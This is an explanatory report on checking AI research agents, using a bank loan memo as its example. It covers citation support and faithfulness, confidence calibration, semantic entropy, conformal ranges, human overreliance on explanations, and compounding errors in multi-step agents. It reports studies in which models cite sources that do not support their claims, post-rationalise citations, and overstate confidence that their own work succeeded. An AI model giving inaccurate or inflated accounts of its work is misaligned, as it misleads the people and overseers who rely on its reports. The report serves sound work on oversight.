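On a larger set of questions, AI-Q's citations had a precision of 87.6% and a recall of 64.5%. This means its citations were mostly good, but about a third of the statements that needed support didn't have it. AI-Q made mistakes in 3.8% of the extracts it took from single documents, but in 70.8% of the sentences in its research notes, which combine several documents. The debt ratio in the loan memo also combines documents, since it needs both the payslips and the credit report.

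Adding a one-sentence instruction not to use information without a citation raised AI-Q's recall to 69.6%. Part of this gain could be chance, because the margin of error is large.

Commercial models have the same weakness. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the accounting firm PwC, tested 14 models as research agents. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of the linked pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims. Claude Opus 4.5 did best. GPT-5.4's links all worked, but the linked pages supported fewer than half of its claims.

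When the researchers let the models search more, by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring may exaggerate this decline because it counted a citation at the end of a passage as the source for every uncited sentence before it. This could penalise a long report for sentences that the citation was not meant to support.

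Agents can also lose citations when they edit. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), OpenAI's research agent lost an average of 7 supported claims and 11 citations when it revised a report. A bank that asks its agent to shorten a memo should therefore recheck the citations.

### Did the model use the source?

A cited document can support a sentence even if the model didn't use that document to write it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, states this, and then searches for a document that supports it. The citation is correct but unfaithful, and researchers call this post-rationalisation.

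Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested for it by planting words:

1. A model answers a question from five passages and cites one passage after each sentence.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences into a passage that the sentence did not cite.
3. They run the model again and check whether the citation has moved to the altered passage.

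In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited that summary instead.

The citation moved for 9–15% of sentences on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set about other web pages. Training models to search, with rewards for right answers, did not make their citations more faithful. All four models were small, so the rates may not apply to the models a bank would use. The test also doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have relied on the Ledger article the first time, and the planted words may have misled it the second time.

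A more direct test is to remove the document. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) scores a document's influence on a claim as

$$P(\text{claim} \mid \text{document present}) - P(\text{claim} \mid \text{document removed})$$

Suppose the agent gives the bank's limit as 43% in all 20 runs with the lending policy in the file, and in 18 of 20 runs without it. The score is 1 − 0.9, or 0.1, so the answer hardly depends on the policy. The agent may have learned the number in training, because 43% was for years a threshold in US mortgage rules. The citation is harmless as long as the policy's limit is 43%. But if the bank lowers the limit to 40%, the agent may still write 43% and cite the new policy. The bank can test for this in advance by changing the number in a copy of the policy.

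The removal test can also miss a source that the model used. If the payslips and the bank statements both show an income of 5,000, removing either one may not change the output.

### Four ways to measure confidence

**Token probabilities.** Multiplying the probabilities of an answer's tokens gives the probability of the whole answer, but this reflects uncertainty about the wording as well as the facts. "Debt payments are 2,300" and "Monthly debts total 2,300" might each get a probability of 40%, even though the figure is hardly in doubt. Many commercial services also don't return token probabilities.

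A user can ask the model to rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. This takes little extra computation and works with any model, but the model generates the rating as text, just as it generates the answer, and the rating can change with the wording of the request.

**Agreement between repeated answers.** The bank asks the same question several times and counts how often the most common answer appears. This works well for a single figure but poorly for sentences, whose wording varies each time.

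**Semantic entropy.** This method measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. Farquhar and colleagues published it in *Nature* in 2024, and OATML's *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their research group at Oxford, sets out the steps:

1. Collect several answers to the same question. About five is usually enough.
2. Calculate the probability of each answer from its tokens.
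3. Group the answers that mean the same thing. A language model can do this by checking whether each answer implies the other.
4. Add up the probabilities within each group.
5. Calculate the entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more groups.

If the token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace them. *HalluScan* (2026) gives the formula for *M* groups, where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*:

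$$H = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \log p_k$$

Suppose the agent reads a blurred payslip ten times and produces five different wordings, each twice. Four of the wordings, such as "5,000 a month" and "60,000 a year", mean the same income, and the fifth gives 6,000 a month. The entropy across the five wordings is 1.61, which suggests a lot of doubt. If answers with the same meaning are grouped together, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2 and the entropy is only 0.50. It would be 0 if all ten answers agreed on the income.

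The grouping sometimes goes wrong. In one of the researchers' examples, it separated answers with a full date from answers with only the year, so a consistent set of answers looked uncertain. The method also takes roughly ten times as much computing as a single answer. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a version that needs less computing because it estimates the entropy from a model's internal activity, but a bank that rents a closed model can't use this version.

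### What calibration means

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of outputs that are correct. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence in each of 200 loan memos, and 150 turn out to be right. The agent is overconfident, because only 75% of the memos were right. A manager who trusted its stated confidence would expect 20 wrong memos, when there are actually 50.

To measure calibration over a whole range of scores, researchers sort the outputs into bins by stated confidence and average the gaps. With *n* outputs in total and *n<sub>b</sub>* in bin *b*, the expected calibration error is

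$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{average confidence}_b - \text{accuracy}_b\big|$$

If the agent also assigns 60% confidence to 200 other memos and 120 of them are right, that bin has no gap between confidence and accuracy. The overall calibration error is then half of 15 percentage points, or 7.5 points.

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a right output and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The 200 memos marked 90% score 0.21. Marking them all 75% would have given 0.1875, the lowest score possible with a single probability. A model therefore gets its best expected Brier score by reporting its true confidence.

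A well-calibrated confidence score can still fail to show which outputs are right. If an agent gets 75% of memos right and gives every memo a score of 75%, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but the loan officer can't tell from them which memos to check. The score also has to be higher for right outputs than for wrong ones.

### How well calibrated are current models?

Some models' confidence scores match their accuracy much better than others', even on the same test. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked six leading models 41 questions about invented finance and insurance documents, three times each. When the models were given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave every answer a confidence of at least 90, with an average of 98.5, but only 82.9% of the answers were right. Claude Fable 5's answers with a confidence of at least 90 had an average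 confidence of 94.5, and 94.8% were right.

With irrelevant documents added to the folder, 72% of all the models' answers that were graded wrong still had a confidence of 80 or more. Some of those answers were right, but the grading program had rejected variants such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". After a provisional correction, the share fell to about 50%.

Other tests also give mixed results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, some practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores (lower is better), at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

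*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) tested models on logical proofs and found calibration errors of 12 to 13 points for the three best, but the error was below one point when GPT-5.2 gave its highest level of confidence. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that newer models state better-aligned confidence than older ones when they judge other models' answers, at least with the researchers' own instructions.

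Agents seem to be worse at judging long tasks. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 difficult software repairs. A second agent, built on the same model, then reviewed each repair and estimated the chance that it worked. The last column of the table shows how often a successful repair got a higher estimate than a failed one. Guessing would give 50%.

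| Model | Average estimate of success | Actual success | Success ranked above failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 58% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 55% |

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs first made it less overconfident. But GPT-5.2 Codex's confidence estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad repairs, so they were no more useful for identifying the failures.

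A bank can correct the average by recalibrating the scores. If memos marked 90% have been right 75% of the time on past applications, it can relabel them as 75%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that agents' scores are useful for ranking but need this correction before anyone reads them as probabilities. But recalibration can't fix a poor ranking, and the rankings in the table are close to chance.

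It is also unclear what an agent's confidence in a single step should measure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that this confidence should predict whether the whole task will succeed, because several next steps may be equally reasonable. In the loan case, confidence should then drop when the agent finds a blurred credit report in step 4, and stay low even if the agent adds up the payments correctly in step 5. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, estimate confidence from patterns across an agent's whole run and report better results than simpler methods on eight benchmarks.

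### Handing over the doubtful cases

In selective answering, the system answers only when its confidence is above a threshold and hands the other cases to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. If the confidence scores are informative, accuracy on those cases rises as coverage falls.

Sánchez's counts for the folder with irrelevant documents show how this works for two models. The table includes only answers with a stated confidence.

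| Lowest confidence accepted | Claude Fable 5: coverage | Claude Fable 5: accuracy | GPT-5.6 Sol: coverage | GPT-5.6 Sol: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 78.9% |
| 60 | 94.9% | 83.9% | 100% | 78.9% |
| 80 | 90.7% | 83.2% | 98.4% | 80.2% |
| 90 | 68.6% | 88.9% | 95.9% | 81.4% |

With a threshold of 90, Claude Fable 5 would hand over 37 of its 118 answers to a person, who would find 14 errors in them. Another 9 errors would remain among the 81 unchecked answers. The same threshold does little for GPT-5.6 Sol, because nearly all its answers have confidence scores above 90. Raising the threshold doesn't always raise accuracy either. Claude Fable 5 gave five answers a confidence between 60 and 79, and all five were right.

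A lender should choose the threshold on one set of past applications and test it on another, because the threshold may fit the first set partly by luck and look better than it is. The best threshold also depends on costs. If a wrongful refusal costs far more than ten minutes of a loan officer's time, the lender should send the officer many cases, even though many will turn out to be fine.

### What conformal methods guarantee

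Conformal methods turn a score into a range or set of answers that contains the right one at least a chosen share of the time. Suppose the agent estimates the monthly income of self-employed applicants from their accounts, and the bank wants a range that is right at least 90% of the time:

1. Take 199 past applications for which the bank has established the true income.
2. Run the agent on each and record how far its estimate was from the truth.
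3. Sort the 199 errors from smallest to largest and take the 180th, because 90% of 199 + 1 is 180. Say it is 120.
4. For each new applicant, report the agent's estimate plus or minus 120.

In general, with *n* past cases and an accepted failure rate α, the bank takes the error at position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{true value is in the range}) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the agent estimates an income of 5,000, the range is 4,880 to 5,120. With debt payments of 2,300, the debt-to-income ratio is between 44.9% and 47.1%. The applicant is over the 43% limit anywhere in that range, so the officer can apply the rule without a more precise figure.

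This guarantee doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, although a bad model will produce ranges too wide to be useful. It does require exchangeability, which means that the past cases and the new one were equally likely to come in any order. This assumption fails if the supplier changes the model, if a recession changes who applies, or if the bank calibrates on tidy accounts and then receives messy ones.

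The guarantee is also an average over all applicants. Suppose a tenth of applicants have recently moved to the country. The range could be right for only 54% of them and 94% of the other applicants, and the overall figure would still be 90%. The bank can check this by repeating the calculation for each group, if it has enough past cases.

### Errors that pass these tests

Suppose a smudge on the scan makes the agent misread the debt payments as 2,030 in all ten runs. Agreement is 100%, semantic entropy is 0, and the stated confidence is probably high. In a news item from the University of Oxford (2024), Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that." *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that consistent errors substantially reduced the performance of all four main types of error detection, including those that use a model's internal activity.

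The citation is more helpful here, because a loan officer who opens page 2 of the credit report can see the right figure. A second model might misread the smudge in the same way as the first. Sánchez found that models from different companies tended to fail on the same questions. The correlation between their results averaged 0.43, or 0.21 after the provisional correction to the grading, so a second supplier's model is not a fully independent check.

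A citation also doesn't help if the source is wrong. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that models repeat inaccuracies from their source material in their outputs. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, recommends asking whether a source is adequate for its purpose, as well as whether it exists and supports the claim.

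For example, retrieval might fetch last year's lending policy, which sets a limit of 48%. The applicant's ratio is 46%, so the agent recommends approval. The cited clause exists, supports the memo's claim, and is the one the agent used. Every run gives the same answer because it fetches the same document. A loan officer who opened the citation would have to check the policy's date to notice the mistake.

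## Do explanations help people judge AI outputs?

Explanations usually make people more willing to accept an AI's output, even when it is wrong. They are most useful when they make the output quick to check, for example by giving the page number for a debt figure, but many people still don't check.

### Better judgment or more trust

A loan officer reading the agent's memo can accept a wrong recommendation, which is overreliance, or reject a right one, which is underreliance. A good explanation reduces both mistakes. An explanation that makes the officer accept more recommendations, whether they are right or wrong, only increases trust.

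Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If there are only two possible decisions and a share *a* of the recommendations is right, the officer's accuracy is

$$a \times \text{share of right ones accepted} + (1-a) \times \text{share of wrong ones rejected}$$

Suppose an agent's recommendations are right 90% of the time, and an explanation leads the officer to accept 90% of the right ones instead of 80%, and 60% of the wrong ones instead of 50%. The officer's accuracy rises from 77% to 85%, even though the officer catches only 40% of the agent's errors instead of 50%. If the agent were right only half the time, the same explanation would leave the officer's accuracy unchanged at 65%.

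Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that explanations in earlier studies had brought people's accuracy closer to that of a much better AI, but that the AI alone would have been more accurate still. They therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. Some participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short argument for the LSAT questions.

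On the beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, compared with 82% for people working alone and 84% for the AI alone. When highlighted words were added as an explanation, accuracy was 88%, and explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This didn't happen on the book reviews, possibly because most people could spot the AI's mistakes there anyway.

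### When checking is cheap

People may accept wrong answers because checking them takes too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues tested this with mazes that had four possible exits (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). A simulated AI chose an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw its path drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line could find the mistake.

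The drawn path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide, it reduced overreliance because following a line is much less work than solving the maze. Written directions such as "left, up, right" didn't help, since participants still had to trace them through the maze. In another version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, but only 15 participants saw it.

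Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets a person verify the AI's answer. They compare a good explanation to the solution of a hard computing problem, which may take a long time to find but little time to check. They sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanations allowed verification. In the five where they did, people and AI together beat either alone. None of the other 24, which include an experiment on lending, clearly showed explanations producing this result. Fok and Weld knew the outcomes when they sorted the studies, so the split may look neater than it is.

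They also argue that faithfulness is largely irrelevant to whether an explanation improves a single decision. An officer who has checked the debt ratio can correctly decline the application, whatever led the agent to recommend declining it.

By this standard, some parts of the loan memo are much better explained than others. The officer can quickly check the debt figure using the page number. But the officer can't check "I found no exception that applies" from a single page and would have to read the whole lending policy, which could take an hour.

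### Explanations written by language models

Language models often explain their answers without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested how these explanations affect people. The researchers gave 308 participants eight yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. The researchers varied whether participants also saw an explanation, links to three sources, or both.

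| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made participants more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, while sources alone helped them tell the two apart. Accuracy was low because the questions chosen were ones that most people in a pilot study had got wrong.

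The best format depends on how often the AI is right. If Theta had been right 90% of the time and participants had behaved the same way, they would have answered 74% of questions correctly with both an explanation and sources, and 69% with sources alone. A lender might still prefer sources alone if accepting a wrong recommendation costs far more than rejecting a right one.

The sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any. That difference may be because more careful participants were more likely to click. The sources in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, whereas research agents often cite pages that don't support their claims.

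Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers were self-contradictory. In one, the answer to the question about Brazil was "yes", but the populations given were 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts Brazil's share at about half. Participants still accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the wrong answers with consistent ones, so the contradictions probably led some people to reject the answers.

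People also find it hard to tell from an explanation how likely an answer is to be right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) reports experiments with 301 people and three models that are now old. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. When a right answer and a wrong one were paired at random, participants' estimates favoured the right one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own token probabilities favoured the right one 75–78% of the time. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about errors that the explanations didn't convey.

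Longer explanations made participants more confident without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. For one model, the long explanations had a median length of 115 words and the short ones 34. If a bank asks its AI agent for longer memos, its loan officers may therefore trust the agent more without getting better at spotting its errors.

Experiments from 2026 give mixed results. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones. Persuasive explanations also made people take longer to decide, without improving average accuracy. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could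 easily be due to chance.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports the best result for explanations, using LSAT questions. When participants saw a language model's explanations, they agreed with its right answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%, and recovered from its wrong answers 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. Their accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%. This fits Fok and Weld's argument, because everything needed to check an LSAT answer is in the question. Bansal and colleagues also used LSAT questions, but their explanations made people less accurate when the AI was wrong. A researcher had written a supporting argument for each wrong answer. A language model may defend wrong answers less skilfully, which would make its mistakes easier to notice.

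### Experiments with professionals

Most of the evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology on 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw a language model's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

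In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. These numbers are small, and a physician who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to see support for it. Nobody saw the model's answer without sources, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the sources.

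The physicians' trust in supported answers was reasonable on average. When most of the physicians who rated a question found a supporting source, the model was right 93% of the time, compared with 66% otherwise. A source that seems to support a wrong answer is dangerous because answers with supporting sources are usually right.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten ratings were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

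Explanations don't necessarily prevent biased AI recommendations from misleading people. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect.

Other professionals have resisted AI errors much better. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations and led a pathologist into error in 12 of those 120.

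Professionals also underuse good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians. The median diagnostic reasoning score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) points out that courts have responded to more than 1,500 cases of AI hallucinations by telling lawyers to review their filings carefully. But existing research barely describes how often AI legal tools fail or how easily lawyers can detect the failures.

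The loan professionals who worked with Cheng and colleagues preferred the trained model's messages, but their ratings don't show whether they would have noticed a wrong figure. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, participants rated how well explanations justified an answer. Explanations without sources averaged 5.5 out of 7, whether the answer was right or wrong. A bank that chooses a memo format by asking its officers which one they like may learn little about which one helps them find errors.

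### People who supervise agents

A person who supervises an agent often sees a record of its steps as well as its answer. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent that uses a computer. Participants given a detailed list of steps and summaries missed small errors that had serious effects. The researchers then designed a display that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate.

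In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked with a programming agent that sometimes produced hidden defects. They were often highly confident when they missed one. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect and misread it. The loan officer could make a similar mistake by checking the memo's division but not the misread figure of 2,030.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several shortcuts that people use when they check AI. For example, they take fluent writing or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy, and experienced developers assume that an agent will follow its stated plan.

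### Three remedies

If people form their own view before seeing the AI's answer, the answer can't influence that view. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an experiment by other researchers that used methods of this kind, such as making people wait for the AI's explanation. With these methods, people accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, and they performed best with the methods they liked and trusted least.

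Deciding before seeing the AI's opinion is not enough by itself. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment did so and still abandoned 23 right answers. Whether the clinician or the AI goes first may also matter less than it seems. Everett, Bunning and Chen tested both orders with 70 clinicians in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, and an AI then combined the two opinions. Clinicians were right 85% of the time when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it came second, compared with 75% using conventional resources.

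For the loan application, a bank could have the officer enter the income and debt payments from the documents before seeing the memo. Software would then highlight any difference from the agent's figures. This takes less time than making a full independent decision, and it would catch the swapped digits in 2,030.

Bansal and colleagues tested explanations that argued for both the AI's answer and its closest alternative. They also tested an adaptive version that gave both arguments only when the AI's confidence was fairly low. With the adaptive version, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps because people who doubted the AI's answer couldn't always work out the right one.

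Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their answers with phrases such as "I am not sure" or "I am sure". They analysed only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In these cases, participants were better at judging which answers were right, but they didn't choose better answers themselves. Most lacked the specialist knowledge to correct the model. When participants overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39%.

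A loan officer is in a better position because the file contains the right debt figure. If the memo marks 2,300 as uncertain, the officer knows which figure to check. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly suggests that explaining uncertainty may reduce overreliance by drawing attention to inconsistencies. But the officer may stop checking anything unmarked, including figures that the agent has confidently misread.

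### Would people be more careful if more were at stake?

Many participants in these experiments were online workers with little reason to care about the answers. Kim and colleagues paid participants a flat $3.75, so those who took the time to open a source earned nothing extra. A loan officer, by contrast, may be held responsible for approving a bad loan.

There is good evidence that incentives affect how much people rely on wrong AI answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues paid people either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct answer in one of their maze experiments, and people relied less on wrong answers when the bonus was higher. But Bansal and colleagues also paid for correct answers, with extra bonuses for doing better than the AI, and explanations still made people accept more of its mistakes.

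Professionals may be more careful with real patients or clients than in an experiment. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested a chatbot with real patients and looked for signs that specialists were copying its assessments. A program couldn't reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is some evidence against copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught an error. However, some lawyers still cite invented cases in court filings, even though they risk fines and damage to their reputations.

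People may also be less careful at work than in experiments. Theta was wrong half the time, while a good loan agent might be wrong once in fifty files. An officer who has just approved forty correct memos has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one, and may have a daily target to meet.

A bank can measure whether explanations help its officers by planting errors in copies of old files. Suppose 20 officers each review 20 memos, four of which contain a wrong figure. Half the officers get the usual memos, and the other half get memos with page numbers and marked doubts. If the first group catches 16 of its 40 errors and the second catches 28, the new format probably helps, although a few careful officers in one group could account for some of the difference. The bank should also count how many correct memos each group rejects, because an officer who rejects everything would catch every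 error.

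## Why is an agent's multi-step work hard to verify?

Small error rates add up over many steps, so an agent that rarely gets a step wrong can still often get the whole task wrong. Checking only the final result misses some mistakes, because an agent can reach the right answer by luck or by breaking a rule. Checking every step takes a long time, and it is hard for both people and AI models to tell which step caused a failure.

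### How errors add up

Suppose each of *n* steps is right with probability *p*, and nobody corrects any mistakes. The chance that every step is right is

$$p^n$$

The loan agent takes ten steps. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, it gets all ten right in about 82% of cases. It would need to be about 99.9% accurate on each step to get all ten right in 99% of cases. If a more complicated application took fifty steps, an agent with 98% accuracy on each step would get them all right only about 36% of the time.

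The formula can underestimate an agent's reliability because agents correct some of their own mistakes. In step 3, for example, the agent compares the income with the bank statements, which should catch a misreading in step 2. If the agent corrects half of its mistakes before they matter, each step is effectively 99% accurate and the chance of finishing without an uncorrected mistake rises to 90%.

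The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, but they tend to cluster in difficult files. Suppose 20% of applications are bad scans, on which the agent gets only 90% of steps right, and it makes no mistakes on the rest. It still averages 98% per step, but it now gets 87% of applications entirely right, which is more than the formula predicts. Among the bad scans, it gets only 35% entirely right.

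*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage data analysis, gives evidence of such clustering, because the same failures recurred. Agents tried each task three times. On one group of tasks, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts at a task right, and the best agent did so on only 11% of tasks.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a measure of how consistently an agent succeeds. Their test has a language model play a customer who wants, say, to return an order. The agent has to follow the company's policy and use its tools, and software then compares the final state of the database with the correct one. The measure, pass^k, is the chance that the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts at the same task. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is its success rate on task *i*,

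$$\text{pass}^k = \text{average of } p_i^{\,k}$$

The similarly named pass@k is the chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts, which is the average of 1 − (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>k</sup>. It rises with more attempts, while pass^k falls. A supplier that quotes pass@k can therefore make an unreliable agent look good.

GPT-4o succeeded on fewer than half of the tasks in 2024, and its chance of completing the same retail customer task in all eight attempts (pass^8) was below 25%. Newer models do better but are still inconsistent. In *E-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on changes to live product data, Kimi K3 succeeded on 73.8% of single attempts. When given three attempts at each task, it succeeded at least once on 87.6% of tasks and all three times on 58.8%. For GPT-5.5, those last two figures were 83.0% and 57.6%.

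If all the tasks had been equally hard for Kimi K3, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 40% of them. Its actual rate was higher, which means it handles some tasks reliably and fails others repeatedly.

This pattern matters to a bank even though each applicant normally gets only one run. Imagine two agents that both succeed 75% of the time. One always succeeds on three quarters of application types and always fails on the rest, so its pass^8 is 75%. The other has a 75% chance of success on each application, so its pass^8 is only 10%. The first agent is much easier to supervise because the bank can identify which types it fails on and send those applications to a loan officer.

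### How long a task can an agent finish?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that agents can complete. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the calculation:

1. Researchers record how long human experts take to do each task.
2. They estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. They find the human time at which that chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. This is the model's time horizon.

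The usual calculation assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. One way to write it is

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls on longer tasks.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Faisal gives a rounder figure of about a working week in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026).

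These headline figures are the job lengths at which the model fails half the time. A manager who assumed an agent could safely do 27-hour jobs alone would see half of them fail.

Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. METR's February 2026 figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were 14.5 hours at 50% success and about one hour at 80%. In the formula, these figures imply a β of about 0.53 and a 99% horizon of about nine seconds. The nine-second estimate is unreliable because it extends the curve far beyond what the data can support. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) also found that the curve has a different shape. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them two minutes, and difficulty rose more steadily outside that range. Still, a 50% horizon is of very little use to a lender that needs 99% accuracy.

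The horizons are also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the tests contain few very long tasks and that researchers have often had to guess how long those would take a person. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the horizons longer or shorter by a factor of 2.3.

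Agents seem to do worse on real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured agents on its own researchers' tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents finished 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, which suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart. At 80% success, the real horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and the extrapolations were 33 and 41 times longer. Those extrapolations rely on a general index of AI capability, so part of the gap may come from the index. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, which would make their agents look worse than they are.

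Progress is also harder to measure on work that requires judgment. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

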